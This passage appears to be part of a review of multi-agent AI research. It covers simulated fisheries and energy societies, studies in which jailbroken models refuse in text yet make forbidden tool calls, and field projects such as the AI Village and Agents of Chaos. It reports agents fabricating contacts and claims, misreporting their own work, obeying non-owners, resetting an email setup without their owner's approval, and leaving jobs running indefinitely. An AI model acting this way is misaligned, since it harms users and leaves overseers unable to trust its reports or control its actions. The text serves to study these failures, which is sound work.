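Rehm's experiment is also the most direct test of what happens when talking agents gain a new power. All the groups can fish and talk, and half can also make laws. Agents write each law as a short computer program that can limit catches, fine members, move savings between them or expel someone. The simulation software tests each proposed law on a copy of the simulation and reports the effects to the agents. If a majority votes for the law, it takes effect and stays in force.

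There were three lakes. The five agents together needed 35 units a round. The table shows the percentage of groups that reached the end without anyone starving. Each percentage is based on 40 runs.

| Lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Talk only about rules | Power to make laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

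Lawmaking seems to have helped where fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. Lawmaking groups also drafted proposals and saw the results of trial runs, which may have helped them understand the lake. A third set of groups that went through the same process without their laws taking effect would show how much the power to make binding laws mattered.

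In the harshest lake, a sustainable catch of 28 units feeds exactly four agents, so one has to leave unless the group has savings to draw on. Agents often proposed expelling members, but across the three lakes they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose trial run listed someone for removal. Many of these proposals were also badly designed, and 91 of the 118 in the harshest lake would have removed two or more agents.

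Rehm then gave some groups a treasury of 100 units. The program didn't pay the money out automatically, so agents still had to pass a law to share it. Survival without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, the same figure as with extended reasoning. In all but one of the successful runs, the group kept all five members. Making one agent a dictator, whose laws needed no vote, raised survival to only 15%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

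Small changes in presentation had large effects on the vote. Rehm took one law from a run and changed when it would expel someone. The law got 8.3% of votes when the expulsion was immediate and the trial run named the victim, compared with 54.7% when the expulsion came later and the trial run showed nobody leaving. The voters understood that the delayed law would still remove someone. When they were given its usual one-sentence summary, two-thirds mentioned the removal in explaining their vote.

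In a related test, a sentence about duty to the community led agents in the harshest lake to accept their own expulsion 91% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a sentence about self-interest. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever sentence they had read, so their stated concerns barely predicted their votes.

### Tools that only supply information

Other experiments add tools to a simulated society, but these often give agents more information and no new actions. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit built at the Japanese company Sakana AI, lets researchers switch an agent's persona, memory and tools on and off. It distinguishes actions, which change the simulation and move it to the next step, from tool calls, which gather information before the agent acts.

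The main example is a simulated stock market in the first days of April 2025, when the United States announced sweeping tariffs. The researchers added information in stages and measured the ratio of buy orders to sell orders.

| What the traders had | Chemical company | Technology company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| A headline about the coming tariffs | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Also a summary of research on tariffs | 0.62 | 0.59 |
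| Also a tool that fetched daily news | 0.44 | 0.55 |

With the news tool, traders turned against the chemical company more than the technology company. Kuroki and colleagues point out that real chemical shares also fell more than technology shares that week, but they compared only three companies of each kind. The tool added one article a day to the agents' input, so pasting the same articles into the prompt should have had much the same effect. The traders could buy and sell in every version, so the experiment measures how news affects agents that can already act.

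The same researchers also did the reverse and added talk to agents that could already trade. When traders spent part of their time on a simulated social network, trading rose by an average of 10% in the chemical company and 20% in the technology company, over only three runs. But the discussion there was about Amazon's new physical shops, so the traders had been given a topic as well as a place to talk.

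*The Agent's Dilemma*, Cremonini's master's thesis from the University of Bologna, compares how a plain agent, an agent with tools and an agent that decides through debate play the Prisoner's Dilemma. All three choose between the same two moves, so this comparison too is about how an agent reaches its decision, and it doesn't test what would change if the agent could take more actions.

### Notes that outlast their authors

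In most of these simulations, a message lasts only as long as some agent's program keeps supplying it. *TerraLingua* (2026) examines what happens when agents can leave written notes. Its world is a grid with scattered food. Agents see only what is near them, talk only to neighbours, and need energy to stay alive. They know their lifespan is limited. The notes, which the researchers call artifacts, stay on the grid after their writers die, and later agents can read and change them.

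Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), the developer's own account, describes agents that recorded routes or the location of food. One agent ordered everybody to report to a particular square, and others answered with a "Freedom Manifesto". Another posted a false warning about food to keep others away while it collected what was there. Because the warning was posted rather than spoken, it could continue to mislead agents that arrived after its author had gone.

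Several agents wrote farewell notes when they were about to die. Cognizant observes that the notes gave no direct survival advantage and interprets them as a sign that the agents wanted to leave a legacy. A simpler explanation is that the agents had been told they were mortal, and their language models had been trained on text that includes many examples of last words.

A note can also be mistaken for a working device. One contained instructions for activating an "Energy Sharing Hub" to transfer 10 energy. Cognizant describes the artifacts as text, so the hub presumably transferred nothing by itself, much like a TinyTroupe action with no function behind it. Agents could give each other energy through a separate action, and some did so just before dying.

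Cognizant gives examples of what can happen in such a world, but doesn't say how many notes were deceptive or how many agents obeyed the order. A program called the AI Anthropologist analysed the runs, so the findings also depend on how well it interprets what agents wrote.

### When every word costs energy

Talk and thought are free in most simulations. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made agents pay for both. Five agents running on small models use energy for every token (a word or part of a word) that they write, including private reasoning:

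cost = 0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

Writing 1,000 tokens uses 30 energy for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter model. On each of 30 days, agents recommend actions to one another, and then each chooses one. They can answer an exam question for a reward of 200, 500 or 800 energy, give energy away, or do nothing. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

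When prompted to maximise their own energy, agents never donated any. The three smaller models stayed active for all 30 days, while the two larger ones lasted 14 and 5.2 days on average. When prompted to maximise the group's total, agents donated energy to revive the larger models, which then stayed active for 19.2 and 10.4 days. One of the small models used 29% of its actions to donate energy and, as a result, shut down at least once in two of the five runs.

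The agents were following an instruction, so calling this self-sacrifice would go too far. Reviving the larger models was also a poor way to follow it, because those models spent more energy than they earned, which tended to drain the group.

Hansen and colleagues also ran the simulation without the daily recommendations. Clashes, in which several agents chose the same question, rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run among competing agents and from 8.6 to 21.4 among cooperating ones. The researchers conclude that discussion plays a vital part in coordination. But agents also saved energy by not talking, so more of them stayed active and competed for the same questions. In another version, where large models lost no more energy per token than small ones, all five agents stayed active and could talk. There were still 19.2 clashes per run among competitors and 20.0 among cooperators. Much of the apparent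 benefit of discussion may therefore have come from having fewer active agents.

Another version let agents spend 10 energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times, and only when competing. Sabotage used up a turn, and an agent usually had more to gain by using that turn to answer a question. Competing agents more often tried to gain an advantage through talk, which didn't use a turn. They recommended the same question to several rivals, who would then have to split the reward, and sometimes asked those rivals for donations.

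The study used models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. It ran each version five times, so small differences between versions could easily be chance. Hansen and colleagues also warn that rewording the prompt could change the agents' behaviour considerably.

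## 2024 to 2026: refusing in words while calling the tool

The agents in these fisheries and energy markets could harm only one another. An agent with working tools for email or medical records can harm people, so it matters whether it refuses harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse mostly through conversations, where a refusal is just a written reply. A model with tools also has to avoid making the tool call that would carry out the request.

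Researchers found in 2024 that models often attempted harmful tasks when given tools, even if they refused the same tasks in chat. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents and ran most of them on imitation websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks when asked in chat and 74% as a browser agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a similar result from Chiang and others, whose web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them when used without the agent software.

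Kumar and colleagues changed the requests as well as the tools. In one example, the chat request is for an email persuading "someone" to share their social security number, while the browser request names Mike and gives his address. Experiments in 2026 controlled the comparison more closely, and some also checked whether a model could refuse in words and still call the tool in the same run.

### Six models with access to private records

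In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in February. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast) and three were Chinese (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). Each model played an assistant in one of six settings: a drug trial, a wealth management firm, a school, a personnel department, a law firm or a company's computer infrastructure. It had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records containing planted personal details. Cartagena and Teixeira used a rule written in ordinary code to identify forbidden calls, which in most settings included any call to a tool that opens sensitive data.

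Each setting had seven scenarios. Most used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The user might claim to be a senior official, invent a medical emergency, or tell the model that it is now an "evil confidant". One scenario simply asked for the restricted data. Every request came in two wordings, one that named the tool and one that gave only the goal.

The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request. The neutral version contained an instruction to use the available tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced version added instructions to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain why the model couldn't comply if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. The tool-encouraging version instead contained instructions to call the relevant tools first and proactively.

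Each run ended in one of four ways. The table shows how often each occurred for two of the models under the tool-encouraging prompt.

| Outcome | Forbidden call | Final reply | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Anything | 16% | 74% |
| GAP | Yes | Refuses and reveals no planted details | 28% | 4% |
| LEAK | Yes | Reveals planted details | 54% | 15% |
| Other unsafe | Yes | Does neither | 2% | 7% |

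The GAP row can make refusals look more reliable than they are, because it is a share of all runs, including those in which the model never refused. To find out how much a refusal is worth, Cartagena and Teixeira calculate a conditional rate:

conditional rate = (text refusals in runs with a forbidden tool call) / (all text refusals)

These figures count only refusals that reveal no planted details. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 gave 266 such refusals, and in 211 of those runs (79.3%) it had also made a forbidden call. A refusal from GPT-5.2 therefore usually did not mean that it had left the data alone. The share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models.

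The safety-reinforced prompt substantially lowered conditional rates, to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek. Compared with the neutral prompt, it raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. But 219 runs, about 5% of those with this prompt, still combined a refusal with a forbidden call. Every model had some of these runs, and almost half of the 219 were in the law firm.

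### Why a rate of zero can mean danger

A model that makes the forbidden call every time and never refuses has a GAP rate of zero. Its conditional rate is undefined, because there are no refusals to divide by. DeepSeek showed a similar but less extreme pattern under the tool-encouraging prompt. It made a forbidden call in half of all its runs, but only about 1% of the runs were GAP cases. The GAP and conditional rates measure whether a model's refusals can be trusted, while the share of runs with a forbidden call measures how often it did what it shouldn't.

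That share is hard to interpret because a model can avoid forbidden calls by not using tools at all. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, 24% of Claude's were safe, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about them. But when a request is malicious and most of the tools give access to sensitive data, calling nothing is often the right response, so excluding runs without calls removes many cases in which a model may have judged correctly. A better test of their explanation would be to measure how often Claude uses its tools when a request is legitimate.

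The scoring takes the refusal from the model's final reply, after all the tool calls have finished. An agent that opens a patient's record and then declines to pass it on therefore counts as a GAP case. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the lookup is itself the violation, which is reasonable for medical records. They also argue that 167 of the 219 remaining cases are hard to explain as exploration, because the agent made only one forbidden call and stopped. But an agent that looked first and then declined would also be expected to make one call and stop.

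Other examples are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting real values, such as social security numbers from the planted data, into its tool calls. In another run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the "evil confidant" prompt was a jailbreak and that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The written reasoning may not show what caused the call, but it does show that Claude recognized the attack before making it.

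The access controls worked in that run because the researchers had switched on a runtime that blocked forbidden calls. Across the models, blocking cut leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. The researchers report that blocking didn't deter models from attempting forbidden calls, but their measure couldn't have detected deterrence. A model received no information about the blocking until the runtime denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe.

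### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

In *Mind the GAP*, the refusal and the tool call occur in the same run. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's refusal in chat predicts what it does when it has tools. Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and come in matched sets of three: chat only, with tools, and with tools and added pressure. Half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. Code checks each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or leaving out a required approval.

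The researchers took the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call in the matched version with tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
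| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to carry out a refused request with tools. Pressure made little difference except in Qwen and Mistral. Command-R's figures are low partly because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

The prompts in a set share an intent but differ in wording. The versions with tools name specific tools, so they also push the model towards using them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separate these influences by keeping the harmful request the same and changing only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight models with public weights on requests from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark.

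Instructions that encouraged tool use had little consistent effect when no tools were present. But when the researchers made tools visible and told the model to answer in ordinary prose, refusals fell in all eight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the time in chat, 55% with tools visible and 10% when told to make the call. For Gemma-4-12B, the most stable model, the rates were 94%, 87% and 78%. The presence of a tool therefore accounts for some of the change. Part of it could still come from the scoring, because a judge model identified refusals in chat while a program looked for tool calls in the other conditions.

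### A refusal direction

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over harmful chat prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is called a refusal direction, because Arditi and others had found that removing such a direction made chat models refuse less and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

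refusal direction = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts), scaled to length 1

For example, suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two kinds of prompt, and the direction is (1, 0). A new prompt that produces (4, 7) has a refusal signal of 4, which is close to the harmful average of 5. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

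The researchers measured this signal just before the model began its reply. On harmful requests, it was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, all except Llama. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe runs. When one unsafe run and one safe run were compared at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

In the runs with tools, the researchers overwrote the weaker signal with its value from the matched chat prompt. This should have stopped the unsafe calls if the weaker signal had been their only cause.

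| Model | Signal with tools | Unsafe calls reversed | By making a safe call | By making no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Weaker | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | Weaker | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | Weaker | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Weaker | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No clear change | 13% | 3% | 9% |

In four models, restoring the signal reversed only a minority of unsafe calls. Gemma was the exception, but it had made unsafe calls on just 13% of the prompts to begin with. Llama's low reversal rate is unsurprising, since it had lost little of the signal. In most reversals the model made no call at all, and 80 to 96% of the calls that the altered models still made were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further stopped more unsafe calls, but it also stopped legitimate ones or made the output incoherent. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still produced coherent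 text cut unsafe calls on harmful prompts from 54% to 24%, and tool use on harmless prompts from 66% to 48%.

The name "refusal direction" also fits some of these models poorly. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often. The direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may partly track whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model is about to refuse it.

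Rodríguez and colleagues compute a direction in almost the same way but call it a harm direction. They find that a direction obtained from chat can still separate harmful from harmless requests when tools are present, so the models haven't lost that information. But models in chat refuse even when the harm signal is fairly weak, while models with tools tend to comply until it is much stronger.

A higher threshold would help explain why restoring the signal had so little effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, because a value high enough to produce a refusal in chat might still be too low with tools. The KU Leuven researchers also found that tools shifted the models' numbers no more along the harm direction than along random directions. Some of the weakening that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore come from a general change in how models process prompts that include tools. This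 remains to be checked, because the two studies tested mostly different models.

### Refusals written after the call

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) simplifies the choice further. The agent has one tool, which fetches a web page, and the request includes the page's address. Harmful requests ask the agent to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes, while harmless ones ask for a summary of the same page. The experiment records whether the agent calls the tool, a decision it makes before seeing the page's contents.

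Seven open models called the tool on 95 to 100% of harmless requests and 8 to 90% of harmful ones, so harmfulness does affect the decision to call. The researchers also reworded parts of 147 requests. Replacing the requested action, such as explaining how to produce something, with a neutral one raised the share of calls by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8 points.

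Of the tool calls on harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. According to Nawal and colleagues, the model wrote the refusal after issuing the call. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

This figure is a share of calls, while GPT-5.2's 79.3% is a share of refusals, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose a model refuses in 40 of 100 runs, makes a forbidden call in 60, and does both in 20. Half of its refusals then come with a call, while a third of its calls come with a refusal. Gupta and colleagues' figure of up to 66% differs from both measures because the refusal and the call come from separate runs.

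Mistral-Nemo sometimes refused in writing and still gave a harmful answer after the page was returned. It wrote a refusal with 46.6% of its calls, and 86.8% of the same calls led to a final answer that a judge model rated harmful. At least a third of the calls must therefore have had both.

Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. It called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but often answered from what it already knew, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful. Judged only by tool calls, it would have ranked as the safest of the seven models. Checking only tool use can therefore miss harmful speech, just as checking only speech can miss harmful tool use. Some agents in Emergence World also behaved well with their tools but spoke dishonestly.

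### Does training a model to refuse in words help?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the text. If they were completely separate, training a model on written refusals would not change its tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this in a small pilot by training each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tools in the data.

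| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before and after | Calls on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |

Three models made far fewer harmful calls and remained useful. Llama-3.2-3B also became less likely to help with harmless requests. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen began repeating fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, using the same recipe, so the failures may reflect the recipe more than the models.

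The three successes show that written refusals and tool calls are connected, at least in those models. So does the safety-reinforced prompt in *Mind the GAP*, which reduced forbidden calls as well as leaks. But the connection is loose, and its strength depends on the model. None of the studies can show which stage of training produced the difference between refusals and calls. Instead of refusal training, developers could train directly on whether a model makes the call. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing the two approaches.

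### What counts as a forbidden call

Some of the calls in these experiments would do little harm in themselves. Nawal and colleagues' tool only reads a web page, and they note that opening a page could be appropriate even for a harmful request, for example to moderate the page's content, so they also score the answer that follows. Many of the forbidden calls in *Mind the GAP* are lookups too, though its tools can also export documents. Opening a patient's file without permission is a breach of privacy, but it is less serious than wiring money out of an account, and a high rate of one doesn't establish a high rate of the other.

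A model can also make a forbidden call out of clumsiness. When asked only to check one setting on a server, DeepSeek found it and then requested the entire configuration, which counted as exposing secrets under the rules. Such false alarms occurred in 14.2% of DeepSeek's legitimate runs, compared with at most 4.5% for any other model. Clumsiness could explain part of DeepSeek's poor record, but not GPT-5.2's.

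A tool call can be ambiguous even when its arguments look damning. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, Gemma refuses to retrieve a privileged legal file, offers to demonstrate how it would use the tool, and insists that it will not execute the call. However, the log contains a properly formed call with an invented case number. Gemma may have meant the call as an illustration, but a runtime that carries out every properly formed call would have run it. In another transcript, Gemma declines to skip the required access request, then offers to fetch the patient's record if the user supplies an ID. The researchers label this a refusal, though Gemma refuses only part of the request.

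All the tools were invented or returned stored data, and Gupta and colleagues didn't execute the calls. Real services have logins and permission checks that would stop some of these calls. A model might also behave more or less carefully if it took the system to be real. Gupta and colleagues tested only open models from 2024 and 2025. Nawal and colleagues mainly tested small open models but repeated part of their experiment on three commercial models, which called the tool on 21 to 44% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones.

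### From one agent to a group

Each of these experiments tests a single agent answering a user, but the results also undermine the common practice of judging agents in groups by their messages. Suppose agent B asks agent A to look up C's bank balance. A replies, "I can't access that", but calls the lookup tool anyway. B sees only the message and carries on as if A had not looked up the balance. A judge model that reads the conversation, as SOTOPIA's does, would record a refusal. In a talk-only simulation that record would be correct, because A would have no tool to call.

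The percentages from *Mind the GAP* are harder to apply to groups of agents. Most of the paper's requests were deliberate attempts to manipulate the model, whereas a request from another agent may be an ordinary part of a shared task. An agent might trust a colleague more than a stranger, or it might have a colleague that checks its tool calls and objects. In a group, an agent that is refused can also ask another agent that has the same tool.

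If B asked five agents in turn, and each independently had a 10% chance of making the forbidden call, the chance that at least one made it would be 41%. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so for them the figure would be closer to 10%. In a mixed group, it would depend heavily on the least careful agent. Measuring the true figure would require running the group with tools and comparing every agent's messages with its calls.

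## 2025 and early 2026: groups of agents with real accounts and computers

The tools in the refusal experiments were mock-ups, so a forbidden call harmed nobody. Other projects have given groups of agents real email accounts and computers, so a mistaken message can reach a stranger. In the AI Village, agents share a chat room and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to try to make six personal assistants misbehave. Many members of Moltbook, the social network for agents, also work as assistants or programmers for their owners, though Moltbook isn't an experiment.

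| | AI Village | Agents of Chaos | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A computer each, with a browser, command line and Google account | A virtual machine each, with a command line, email and the chat service Discord | Posts, comments and votes, plus whatever each owner has provided elsewhere |
| Who can talk to the agents | Each other; viewers until mid-2025; anyone by email | Their owners, other researchers and other agents | Other agents, and people posing as agents |
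| Length | Weekdays since 1 April 2025 | Two weeks in early 2026, around the clock | Since late January 2026 |
| Records | Chat, actions, memories and thoughts | Chat logs, emails and the agents' files | Public posts and comments |
| Human direction | A goal most weeks and, by 2026, one to four further messages a week | People started most actions | Disputed |

### The AI Village

The charity Sage started the AI Village with four agents running for two hours a day. By June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who follows the project as an outside observer, counts 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

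An agent's turn works much as it does in a simulation, but the actions include clicking at a point on a real screen, and the agent sees the result as a screenshot. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works* (2026), explains that the program prompts the agent about every 40 actions to write down what to remember, and the agent then starts again with only its notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. One agent stopped recording that it had a Twitter account and never tweeted again.

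At first, anyone watching could join the chat. Viewers got agents unstuck, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. The organisers closed the chat to viewers in mid-2025, though their accounts differ on whether this happened by June or in August.

AI Village's review of its first nine months, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), lists several successes. With people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park to hear a story the agents had written. Mostly without help, they also sold about $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed and gained 98 newsletter subscribers.

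These results show that agents can get people to do things in the real world, but people also contributed to the results. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how the agents first chose to write a story. The organisers hinted that this was a little unambitious, and the idea of a 100-person event came from Twitter. Viewers of the project were often also its customers and audience. The agents ran their experiment without a control condition, so they couldn't answer the question they set out to study. The organisers also had to stop them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

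### The contact list that didn't exist

While planning the park event, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. No such list existed, but the other agents believed o3, and each lost more than eight hours as a result. Agents in talk-only simulations also agreed too readily, but doing so could waste only conversation.

Tekofsky suggests in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025) how o3 came to treat things it had made up as true. When it lacked information, it often wrote a plausible placeholder, such as a name or number, in its notes. After it had shortened the notes a few times, the placeholder remained but the remark that it was invented was gone. This is a guess based on examples, but it fits the way the program stores memories.

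Agents could also catch each other's errors when there was a record to check. Viewers once persuaded the agents to hold a vote on whether o3 should remain leader, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without counting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3.

Sharing information sometimes helped. In a week-long contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher. When the organisers reran the contest without this sharing, agents stuck with whichever game they had found first. But in a few experiments, a single agent working alone on one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group. Distraction and error seem to have cancelled out the gains from working together.

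### Three hundred emails

In autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, first to charities about a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, then to journalists about a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

One charity, Heifer International, replied, and it turned the website down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents exaggerated this claim as they repeated it, and eventually Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Opus's notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, but it apparently never noticed the conflict.

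The emails about the puzzle game went the same way without a misleading message from one agent to start them off, which suggests that such a message isn't the full explanation. Most of the agents were accurate at first, but after five to ten emails they started inventing things, including testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. An agent trying to persuade people may start inventing things because each email needs to be more impressive than the last.

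The agents also misreported their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had sent emails and set up promotional pages for its shop, and a fan wrote in to say that it hadn't. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests after doing only a fraction of them. CAMEL's agents in 2023 had made empty promises because they could only write messages, but these agents made false claims even though they had the tools to do the work.

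Tekofsky reported in November 2025 that no agent had been caught writing down an intention to lie and then lying. According to AI Village's review, a later search of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases (about one in 1,700) in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so. This rate is a poor measure of how often the agents made false statements, because many of the false claims in the emails had no such written plan behind them, and a summary can leave out parts of the full reasoning.

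The organisers responded by telling agents not to send unsolicited messages. Agents must now submit the recipient and content of any new outreach for a person to approve. The rule is sensible, but by Binksmith's account, an agent whose request is refused is told not to send the message. If the email account still works, the rule depends on the agent obeying it.

### Busywork and newer models

AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers* (2025) counts each model's words and messages, and attributes the differences between models mostly to the speed of each company's service and the surrounding software. Agents in a group chat could easily talk instead of working, but the counts don't show how much working time they spent chatting.

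Some agents looked busy without chatting. GPT-5 and o3 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. In 2026, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what everyone was doing. Others used their tools to find more places to talk. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments.

The newer models of late 2025 were nevertheless much better workers. GPT-5.2 didn't abandon its goals or invent resources as o3 had. Gemini 3 Pro carried on after setbacks, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had concluded that it was trapped when it was clicking in the wrong places, and had published a plea for help. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. The only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves.

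Each model had only one copy in the Village, with one set of memories, so the model's character is hard to separate from its history. Gemini 3.1 decided to avoid some discussion threads where agents were repeating themselves, and wrote down which ones. When it later shortened its notes, this reminder became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". A fresh copy of the same model might never have developed that worry.

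More capable agents didn't always get better results either. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that a second fundraiser brought in $510, about a quarter of the first one's total. The agents produced better websites and a promotional video, but fewer people were following them. They had also just spent a week on sites for agents, so they mostly advertised to other agents.

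### Six assistants and twenty testers

In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging services, a memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and had the final say over it. The agents could run any command on their virtual machines and edit their own instructions.

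The program also wakes an agent every half hour to check whether anything needs doing. This feature often failed during the study, and the agents rarely acted on their own initiative anyway, so most of the events described below began with a request from a person.

The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong, not how often, so they counted a single successful attempt as a vulnerability, however many had failed before it.

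Agents carried out many requests from people who weren't their owners. Mira and Doug, the two Claude agents, listed, moved and created files for a researcher who had no authority over them. After another researcher claimed to be short of time, Ash, a Kimi agent, gave him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

The researchers tested whether agents would protect private information by planting an invented social security number and bank account in the email of Jarvis, another Kimi agent. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number. But when a researcher asked for the full emails, it handed them over, including the number and bank details. Jarvis seems to have reacted more to the wording of the first request than to the information itself. Similarly, models in the previous experiments refused a request in chat but carried it out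 through a tool.

In the most destructive case, a researcher emailed Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and it double-checked with the researcher, but not with its owner, before going ahead. The reset cut Ash off from its email, and the owner had to set it up again by hand.

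Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues at one point say that Ash deleted the owner's entire mail server, but it had deleted only the local setup. The false report may be the more serious problem, because an owner who believes the message is gone has no reason to look for it and delete it.

Conversations that would have been merely repetitive in a talk-only simulation left jobs and programs running on the owner's machine. A researcher asked Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. That many tokens cost little, but Flux also scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. In another test, Ash started two background programs with no instruction to stop.

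Some promises failed because the agent had no way to carry them out. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. He rejected each apology as inadequate, and Ash made further concessions each time, until it had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. It then said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept responding because it had no way to ignore a message in OpenClaw. The standoff ended when Ash's owner told it that it could stay.

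### How a message becomes an action

When a talk-only agent receives the message "Delete your files", it can only write a reply. If the agent has a command line and accepts the message, it can delete the files, so the message also works as an instruction to a computer.

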